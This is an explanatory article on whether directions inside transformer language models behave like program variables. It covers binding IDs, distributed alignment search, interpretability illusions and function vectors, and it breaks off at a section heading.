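# Do directions inside large transformers behave like variables? Approximate variables and soft symbols in neural networks

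## What a variable is, and how a direction in a network could be one

In computing and mathematics, a variable is a slot that can hold different contents at different times, and its current contents are its value. Variables let a short program handle an unlimited number of cases. For example, a line that adds sales tax to a price works for every price because it refers to the slot rather than to a particular number. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such slots in their design. They are neural networks, which turn text into long lists of numbers and put those lists through many rounds of multiplication and addition. Training on text, rather than a programmer, sets the multipliers. Yet these models write working programs, do algebra and keep track of who owns what in a story, all of which seem to need variables. One possible explanation is that training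 produces something close to variables within the lists of numbers.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives language models a slightly longer version of this text: "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. Where does Bob live?" A program could answer the question with two records.

```
record 1:  person = Alice   country = France
record 2:  person = Bob     country = Thailand
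find the record where person = Bob, and return its country
```

Here "person" and "country" are slots, and Alice, Bob, France and Thailand are values. The record number links Bob to Thailand but carries no information about anyone. If Bob moves to Peru, one value changes and the search stays the same. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) explain in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* that a variable in an ordinary computer is an address that points to a place in memory. Because the address is separate from the contents, one procedure can work on any input.

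### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and then works through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). At every layer it holds one list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector.

What matters most here is how the layers pass their results on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, set this out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer computes something from the current activation vector and adds the result back to it. So the vector at any depth is a running total:

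embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries per token in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer contributes stays there until another layer cancels it. The stream can therefore serve as a kind of memory.

Each layer of a standard transformer has an attention part and a second part that works on every token's vector separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, and in these models the information moves from earlier tokens to later ones. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's activation vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. (This "value" is the material the head copies, not the value of a variable.) The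 head then multiplies the query at the receiving token by the key at each token so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score, which is higher when the query and key match better. It converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, adds up the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the total by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream of the receiving token.

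In the Alice and Bob example, the model has to produce the answer after the final question mark. The most direct way is for an attention head to attend to "Thailand" and copy from that token. The key at "Thailand" must then match a query about Bob, but the word itself carries no information about Bob, so an earlier step has to connect the two.

### Concepts as directions that add up

Usually, no particular entries among the thousands hold "France". Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so no single entry is special. Researchers instead look for directions, which are fixed patterns of numbers spread over many entries. In a space of two numbers, a direction can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding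 in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, in a space of several thousand numbers, one activation vector can extend different distances along thousands of directions, and each distance can encode how strongly some feature is present. Several directions together span a subspace, the way two arrows span a plane.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts in this way and that the concepts add up. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as a plain sum. If a vector h encodes the concepts C₁ to Cₙ, then

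h = emb(C₁) + emb(C₂) + … + emb(Cₙ),

where emb(C) is the vector for concept C. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give a toy case in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*: if "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. The best-known evidence is older than transformers. In vectors from an earlier type of language model, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the step from "king" to "queen", as if gender were an arrow one could add to a word.

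*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Researchers have found features that networks store as circles, spirals or nested shells, so the strong version is false. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a linear representation should name the model, the place in it, the feature and the data.

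Whether researchers find a linear representation can depend on which feature they test for. One network, trained on records of the board game Othello, seemed at first to hold no clean linear record of the board. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information out of activation vectors, told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers trained the same kind of probe to tell "my stone" from "your stone", accuracy reached 99%, so the network did have linear directions for the board, but for a feature nobody had thought to test. In language models, the relation between a country and its capital is linear while the relation between a company and its chief executive is not, apparently because countries and their capitals occur together more often in the training text.

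### What a plain sum loses

If a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, because addition ignores order. McCoy and colleagues use this pair to introduce what cognitive scientists call the binding problem: how a network records which content belongs in which position, or with which other content. Similarly, Alice + France + Bob + Thailand equals Alice + Thailand + Bob + France, so the sum doesn't determine where Bob lives.

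A transformer partly avoids this difficulty because it keeps a separate vector for each token. But an attention head's output is itself a weighted sum, and the difficulty returns whenever one vector has to hold the content of a whole sentence.

The totals would differ if every pairing of word and position had its own direction, with one for cats as subject and an unrelated one for cats as object. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words and ten sentence positions would need half a million directions, and whatever the network had learned about cats as subjects would not help it with cats as objects. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models work like this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had raised much the same objection to networks with one unit per pairing. In *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus notes that such a network can record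 that Dweezil is the one doing the loving only if it already has a unit for Dweezil in that role, so it can't record the same fact about someone new. Other codes, such as tensor products, build the vector for a pairing from separate vectors for the content and the position.

The dispute is much older than transformers. People can tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", and it was not obvious how a network with adjustable connections could make the same distinction in sentences it had not been trained on. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs structured symbols, and that a network that could do this would only be a symbol system built out of different parts.

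### A value, a variable and a tag

Researchers say "direction" of things that do quite different jobs, and it is easy to find one and report another.

A direction can stand for a single value. For example, the vector at the token "France" extends far along some direction, while the vector at "Thailand" does not. Researchers at Anthropic found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased the activity along it, the model's text turned towards the bridge. The France direction corresponds to the word "France" in the program above. Like that word, it is not a variable, because moving along it changes only how strongly France is represented.

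A variable must be able to take different values, which generally requires a subspace in which different positions stand for different values. The days of the week are a well-studied example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the seven days in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use this arrangement to calculate which day falls a given number of days after another. It is now less clear whether the arrangement is really a circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday subspace using seven versions of each text that differ only in the final day. It tests whether vectors that seem to lie between two days have moved around a ring or have only shifted with the context. The shape matters less to whether the subspace is a variable than the fact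 that the same small region can represent Monday at one time and Thursday at another.

When a slot holds an amount, a single direction may be enough, with distance along it as the value. Lee and colleagues list the latitude and longitude of places among the features that researchers have found stored this way. An amount can also take up several dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model counts characters so that it can break lines at the right width, and traces the count to a six-dimensional subspace. In a text that had reached 42 characters, overwriting those six dimensions was enough to change the model's line-breaking.

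Showing that a subspace is a slot requires testing more than one value. If the information about Bob's country sat in one region when the country was Thailand and in another when it was Peru, no part of the network would correspond to "country". *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tests for this problem by overwriting one subspace at a time and scoring how concentrated the effects are. The score is close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the change in output, and 0 if every subspace contributes equally.

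Finally, a tag links two items without describing either, as the record number does. Feng and Steinhardt call their version a binding ID. On their account, the vector at "France" is roughly a vector for France plus a vector for tag 0, the vector at "Thailand" is roughly a vector for Thailand plus a vector for tag 1, and "Alice" and "Bob" carry the matching tags. The model answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's. This would supply the connection that the attention head needed, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models also retrieve linked items in other ways. Finding tag 1 would show how the model links Bob to Thailand, but not where it stores "Thailand".

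### Five tests of a variable

A small experiment in Marcus's chapter makes precise the demand that a rule apply to anything one puts into the slot. Suppose the training examples are 1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100, 1110 → 1110 and 0000 → 0000, and the test input is 1111. People answer 1111, because they take the rule to be "copy the input", f(x) = x. Marcus trained a simple network only on inputs that ended in 0, and it generally answered 1110 when given 1111. Back-propagation, the standard training method, changes each connection by an amount proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit was always at 0 during training, so its connections never changed, and what the network learned about the other three columns did not carry over. Marcus's argument predates transformers and covers simple networks called multilayer perceptrons that spread a variable over several units.

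Marcus lists what a system needs for this: variables distinct from their instances, a way to bind variables to instances, relationships between variables, operations that apply to any instance, and a way to learn those relationships from examples. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) define symbolic algorithms by their "precise, abstract, mutable variables". These ideas give five tests for whether a subspace in a trained network behaves like a variable.

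1. It can take different values. The part of the network that holds Thailand for Bob must be able to hold France or Peru. This is what "mutable" means, and a direction for France alone fails it.

2. One can read it and overwrite it without disturbing the rest. Marcus pictures variables as buckets, which one can empty and refill separately. Writing Peru into Bob's slot should change the answer about Bob and leave Alice in France. Reading alone proves little, since a probe may pick up information that the network never uses. The character count does well here: when researchers erased its subspace, the effect was large only where the next token was a line break.

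3. Operations treat all its values alike. Whatever copies "Thailand" into the answer should copy "France" by the same steps. Marcus rules out lookup tables on this ground. A table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve and 3 with Cain gives correct answers, but it contains no operation on a variable.

4. It can combine with others so that arrangement matters. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), who restate Marcus's requirements in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, illustrate this with two phrases, one about a book on a table and the other about a table on a book. The parts are the same, and a system must be able to recover which is on which. A plain sum of word vectors fails.

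5. It works for values and combinations not met before. In another of Marcus's simulations, a network trained on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily" failed to complete "a blicket is a …", which people do at once. The third test can come out well while this one fails, if a network handles every familiar value by the same steps and breaks down on the first strange one.

Computer memory passes all five tests exactly, every time. "Precise" is the hardest requirement in Grant and colleagues' definition for a network to meet, because an activation vector can always be slightly off. A subspace that passes the tests in most cases, with some errors, is an approximate variable. "Soft symbol" is a looser term for any reusable, combinable pattern of activity whose identity is a matter of degree.

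## How researchers test whether a direction acts as a variable

The weakest evidence that a subspace holds Bob's country is that researchers can read the country from it. They collect activation vectors from many texts, label each one with the right country, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe also succeeds on new texts, the vectors contain the information, but the model may never use it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a case in which researchers could decode a prompt's moral framing from a model's activations. The framing's direction was almost at right angles to the one that determined the model's verdicts, and the framing had no measurable effect on them.

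To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the output changes.

### Copying activations from one run to another

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with an example about two landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model continues with "Paris" rather than "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

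A successful patch doesn't show what the component carries, which might be the finished answer, the name of the tower, or only the fact that the landmark is French. Some patches are also bound to succeed. Replacing the whole vector at the last token after the last layer has the same effect as replacing the text, because the prediction depends only on that vector. A failed patch isn't conclusive either, since backup components that are normally inactive can take over.

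### Comparing the network with a program

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines patching with a prediction of the result. The researchers first write a small program for the task, with named variables. They can then work out what the program would return if one variable took the value it had on a different input. Making the corresponding change in the network is called an interchange intervention.

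Given the text about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand and the question "Where does Bob live?", the program finds that Bob is in record 2 and returns Thailand. Given a second text, "Carol lives in Peru. Dave lives in Chile. Where does Carol live?", it finds that Carol is in record 1. If we run the program on the first text but set the record number to 1, its value in the second text, the program returns France.

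France is a useful prediction because it is neither the first text's answer (Thailand) nor the second's (Peru). If the network also switches to France when researchers copy the supposed record number across, they can't have copied a finished answer. If they had instead chosen "Bob's country" as the variable and copied Peru into it, an output of Peru would have matched the program's prediction, but it would also have been expected if the subspace simply held the final answer.

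The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. If the outputs match for every input and every intervention, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it correctly describes the network's behavior both in normal use and under internal changes. Geiger and colleagues expect perfect matches to be rare in networks trained on complex tasks, so they use the score to measure how closely a program describes the network.

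### Distributed alignment search

Earlier versions of the test swapped groups of neurons, which fails when a variable is spread over all the neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns which directions to swap.

1. Write a program for the task and choose one of its variables.
2. Choose a layer and a token in the network, and a number of dimensions k for the variable.
3. Start with some rotation R of the activation space. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
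4. Run the network on a base text and a source text. Rotate both activation vectors, overwrite the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, rotate back, and let the base run continue.
5. Compare the output with the program's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the predicted output becomes more likely. Repeat for many pairs of texts.
6. Fix R and compute the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

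If the columns of a matrix P are the k directions that the rotation picks out, the swap in step 4 is

h_new = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base).

Suppose a network stored the record number in a two-number vector (a, b), and DAS learned the rotation (0.8a + 0.6b, −0.6a + 0.8b). The first rotated coordinate is −1 for record 1 and +1 for record 2. The second encodes something unrelated, such as the topic of the text.

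```
                          activation       rotated
base (about Bob)          (−0.4, 2.2)      ( 1, 2)
source (about Carol)      (−1.4, 0.2)      (−1, 1)
base after the swap       (−2.0, 1.0)      (−1, 2)
```

The swap changes the record from 2 to 1 and leaves the topic unchanged, so the network should answer France. Copying the first raw number instead would have produced (−1.4, 2.2), which rotates to (0.2, 2.6). This matches neither record and also changes the topic.

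Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural program has one variable for whether the first pair is equal and another for the second pair. DAS found subspaces for both in the network's first layer, with a score of 1.00 where chance is about 0.5, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. A rival program that stores the identity of the first object also solves the task perfectly, but it scored between 0.49 and 0.55. (All these scores come from the pairs that trained the rotation.)

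The second experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows that a subspace can score perfectly without storing the variable being tested. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. For example, a man talking in a taxi implies a man talking in a car. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But when they looked for structure within the subspace, it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The subspace stored "taxi" and "car", and the network had not yet computed the relation between them. The equality subspace in the comparison network did not split this way.

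In DAS, researchers set k, the number of dimensions, by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a version that learns k along with the rotation. Neither version guarantees a match. Grant and colleagues searched for number variables in small networks, and their results ranged from very high scores to outright failures.

### Splitting the space before naming the variables

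DAS can find only variables that someone has already thought of. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn instead divide the activation space into subspaces first, then investigate what each one represents.

Huang and Hahn's method relies on the fact that a variable has one value at a time. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it is not also Bob. In a three-dimensional example, one variable has three values, each with its own arrow in the horizontal plane, and a second variable uses the vertical axis. From directly above, every data point appears on one of three lines, close to its nearest neighbour. From the side, the two variables mix, so the points spread over the whole plane and their nearest neighbours are further away. Huang and Hahn therefore train a rotation to minimize the distance from each point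 to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. They start with many small subspaces and merge two of them whenever a point's position in one is too predictable from its position in the other.

On artificial data, the method recovered the known groups of features almost perfectly. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn tested it on five pieces of information that earlier researchers had traced through the model, such as the previous token and the position of the subject's name. Their concentration score is close to 1 when a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. They consider scores above 0.6 satisfactory, but the basic score for one of the five was only 0.50.

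Huang and Hahn also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text falsely stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then had it complete a repetition of that statement. On prompts of this kind, the model's answer matched the text rather than the stored fact around 60% of the time. When they overwrote one 256-dimensional subspace with activations from a version about an invented person, about whom the model had no stored facts, the answer matched the text every time. When they instead disrupted the false statement and copied the same subspace from that run, the share of answers matching the stored fact did not change. The subspace therefore seems to carry stored facts rather than the text's claims. The detailed mechanism in this model is unknown, and some of the smaller subspaces had no clear interpretation. Even the smallest had 32 dimensions, which is far too coarse to isolate a variable with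 two values.

Unlike DAS, the search uses only activations, not the model's output, so it can't pick a subspace merely because overwriting that subspace changes the answer.

### Swaps that succeed through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed how DAS can do this. A swap along a direction works only if the activation along it differs between the two runs and changing that activation affects the output. When the model really uses a variable, a single direction meets both conditions. But the sum of two unrelated directions can also meet both, even if each direction meets only one. The first direction is disconnected, which means that the activation along it differs between the runs but later computation multiplies it by zero. The second is dormant, which means that changing the activation along it could affect the output, but the activation is the same in both runs.

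One published example is a network with three hidden numbers that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first is disconnected because its weight is 0, the second is dormant because it is normally 0, and the third carries the input to the output. Researchers can run the network on input 1 and replace the component of its hidden numbers along the direction halfway between the first two with the component from a run on input 5. This changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap gives exactly the output for input 5, even though the third number, which normally carries the input, is still 1.

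Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands some milk to someone, the model predicts Mary as the recipient. It does so partly by encoding whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to look for this information in the layer-8 MLP, the part of the layer that works on each token separately. The MLP expands the vector to 3,072 numbers and a matrix then reduces it to 768, so at least three quarters of the expanded dimensions are disconnected. Swapping along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Without the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%, and swapping the whole MLP activation increased the preference by 8%. In the residual stream after layer 8, all three versions of the swap reversed the preference, reducing it by 123.6%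 to 140.7%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the third hidden number in the copying network, the agreed right answer. Part of that direction is also disconnected, because some combinations of the second and third numbers cancel in the output. Without this part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct direction.

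Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP result was a success. The swap made the model choose the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 does the task with 91.6% accuracy, and they consider such a low score a failure to find anything. They had seen scores around 85% with Boundless DAS on the language model Alpaca. They also criticise a further experiment, on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way learns only to return the other text's answer.

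The low accuracy matters less than Wu and colleagues suggest. Several parts of a model usually contribute to a decision, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. Their direction also worked on names and sentence patterns that were not in the training data. But the reply does show that a disconnected part does not prove an illusion. Swapping the whole MLP activation gives better evidence of one. If the layer normally passed on the position of the name, the swap should have weakened the model's preference, but it strengthened it. Neither side disputes the direction in the residual stream, which Wu and colleagues found again with a score of 70%.

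### Effects larger than the network's own

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared swaps learned by DAS with swaps of the whole vector on 90 tasks, in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. The DAS swaps often changed the output more than the whole-vector swaps did. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. For example, suppose that the two runs differ by (1, 0) and that the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole difference raises the output by 1. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because this also changes the second coordinate, which was the same in both runs.

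DAS normally trains for the highest possible probability of the predicted answer, which rewards such directions. Just before the output, its typical effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the whole text, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training goal, aiming for an effect equal to that of replacing the whole text, and the result was typically within 3% of it. Deeper inside six small models, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect where copying the whole vector had no detectable effect, though these DAS effects were mostly small.

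A related objection is that swaps create activations that never occur naturally, because DAS puts coordinates from one run next to coordinates from another. In the copying network, for example, no input produces (3, 2, 1). Some of these unnatural states are harmless, because they differ from natural ones only in ways that don't affect behaviour. Others activate pathways that are otherwise hidden, according to a 2026 study by Grant and colleagues that Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss. One response is CDAS, a variant that trains the swap to reproduce all the next-word probabilities from the source run. It removed most of the excess just before the output but helped much less inside the network. There it still produced effects at 3,720 places where the whole-vector swap had none.

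### How flexible the map may be

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without it, under reasonable assumptions, some map will match any neural network to any algorithm. Roughly, a flexible enough map can itself recover the input from the activations, compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for, and write back activations that lead to the required output, so a perfect score would give no information about the network.

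Researchers usually respond by keeping the map linear, which has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have mostly looked with linear tools, and small recurrent networks do store sequences non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be for a given gain in accuracy. A high score with a rotation is therefore evidence for a variable if we assume the network stores it linearly, and a low score may only mean that the network stores the variable non-linearly.

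### A picture of tidy clusters

In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) visualize what they call the binding subspace of Qwen2.5-7B, though they name the coding version of the model in the appendix that contains the visualization. They wrote 1,000 random programs with variables named a to z and collected the layer-20 activation vector wherever a program referred to one of these variables. In the visualization, the vectors form a separate cluster for each letter. Zhao and Du conclude that the model has learned abstract variable types that do not depend on the surrounding code.

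The islands in Zhao and Du's picture are due in large part to how they made it. They first trained a probe to predict the letter and kept the 30 dimensions it relied on most. Then they used UMAP, which flattens data into two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. They could expect the letters to separate in the picture because they had chosen dimensions that separate them well. The picture shows that 30 dimensions are enough to recover the letter in many different contexts, but not that the model uses those dimensions, because Zhao and Du did not test whether changing them affects the output.

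The picture also does not show binding. Each vector comes from the token where the variable's name appears, and the residual stream at that token starts with the embedding of the name. We would therefore expect a vector at the letter v to still carry information about v in any transformer. The picture does not test whether the vector also records what v currently stands for, which binding would require.

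Zhao and Du ran one causal test, on attention heads. Switching off the eight heads that attend most strongly from a variable to its definition reduced the coding model's accuracy at filling in missing Python variables from 0.890 to 0.853, while switching off eight random heads reduced it only to 0.882. This is evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't show whether the 30 dimensions do. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also plots clusters for binding, using prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes, and then intervenes on the same subspaces.

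### Controls for a convincing claim

Researchers should test a learned subspace on names and sentence patterns that were not in its training data, because Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when trained on only a few names. But such tests will not reveal every problem. On unseen prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about things such as cities, Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects in 223 of the 224 cases where inflation was possible.

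The same search should fail on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which could only guess at the comparison task. DAS could not raise the score above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because there was so much random structure to choose from. Large language models also give DAS a lot of structure to search, so a score is evidence of a variable only to the extent that it exceeds the score from an untrained network.

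Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of copying the whole vector at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the text. Their example is a small Qwen model reading the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At "sweet" in layer 8, the learned direction had 0.53 of the effect of replacing the whole text, and the whole vector had 0.54, so the direction accounts for what the network does there. At "cherished" in layer 10, the learned direction had 0.86 and the whole vector had 0.10, and most of the learned effect came from the training goal. They advise against treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses a place if copying the whole vector there has no effect.

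Researchers should also check that a swap leaves other variables unchanged. RAVEL includes this check in its score, and copying the whole vector fails it because that overwrites every variable.

Researchers can also look for the parts of the network that write the variable and the parts that read it. Makelov and colleagues found that attention heads identified in earlier work as the source of the position signal write to their direction in the residual stream. They also computed, without using DAS, the direction that would most shift the attention of the heads that copy the name into the answer. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical and two random directions would typically score about 0.03.

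## Directions that are reused across contexts and combined

A language model that completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text. In the first case, some pattern inside the model represents Texas, and replacing it with the pattern for another state should change the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this replacement on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

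### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They could then trace which features strengthen or weaken which others on a given prompt. In the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

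This trace describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it in the original by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals, while suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. The researchers then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

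Sacramento is also the right answer to the Oakland prompt, so the swap may have copied a finished answer. The suppression results make that unlikely, because the state and the request for a capital could be removed separately. A stricter test would put California into a question about something else, such as the state's largest city.

Some replacements, all of them places that are not US states, also needed a stronger intervention than others. The model also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

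Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successful cases, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it misses any computation that works by changing where the heads attend.

### One operation in three languages

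The same researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three traces.

Researchers could change three parts of the computation independently. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language changed only the language of the answer.

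This looks much like a small program with slots for the operation, the word and the language, except in two respects. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as in their original prompt before the answer changed, and the reported swaps used six times the original activity, whereas a slot in a program needs no amplification. The shared features also promote English answers more directly than French or Chinese ones.

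The most surprising case of reuse involved addition. One of the features the model uses to compute 36 + 59 is active when it adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model gave 1998.

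However, this feature is one entry in a memorised addition table, the kind of lookup that Marcus rules out. It covers only one pair of final digits, so a different pair needs a different feature.

### Function vectors

Something like the antonym features appeared earlier in work on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the model continues with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for where the model records the task, using a five-step procedure.

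1. Collect many prompts that show examples of one task, and average the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Run the model on these prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of 448.
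4. Add up the average outputs of these heads for one task. The total is the function vector of that task.
5. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

In the main test, the new prompt contained a word and no examples. Adding the selected heads' outputs raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translations. For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole activation vector instead gave an accuracy of only 9.5%.

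Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of x 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without it. The French vector sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence too, so it encoded more than single-word translation.

Function vectors seem to do more than make certain words more likely. The vector for capitals promotes "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", for example, but promoting the right words isn't enough to perform a task. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that promoted the same top 100 words to the same degree as the originals, and the substitute for antonyms reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when inserted in late layers, which suggests that they start a computation that later layers carry out. Todd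 and colleagues compare them to function references in programming, which let a program pass around the name of a procedure without running it.

If these vectors behave like values in a slot for the current task, it should be possible to build new tasks from old ones. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". To make a vector for "give the capital of the last country", they calculated

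v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy).

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, with a function vector extracted from examples of the combined task, and with a vector calculated from three other tasks.

| Task for the last item in the list | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
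| First letter, capitalised | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Company that makes the product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalised word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

The calculated vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, and on three it also beat prompting with ten examples. It almost always failed on the antonym and French tasks. Todd and colleagues suggest that combining vectors may depend on the two parts using different mechanisms, one that selects a word and another that transforms it.

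*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) added a vector trained for antonyms to one trained for French translation, to get the French antonym of an English word. The sum was competitive, but a vector trained on the combined task did better.

### Why a task vector may fail to transfer

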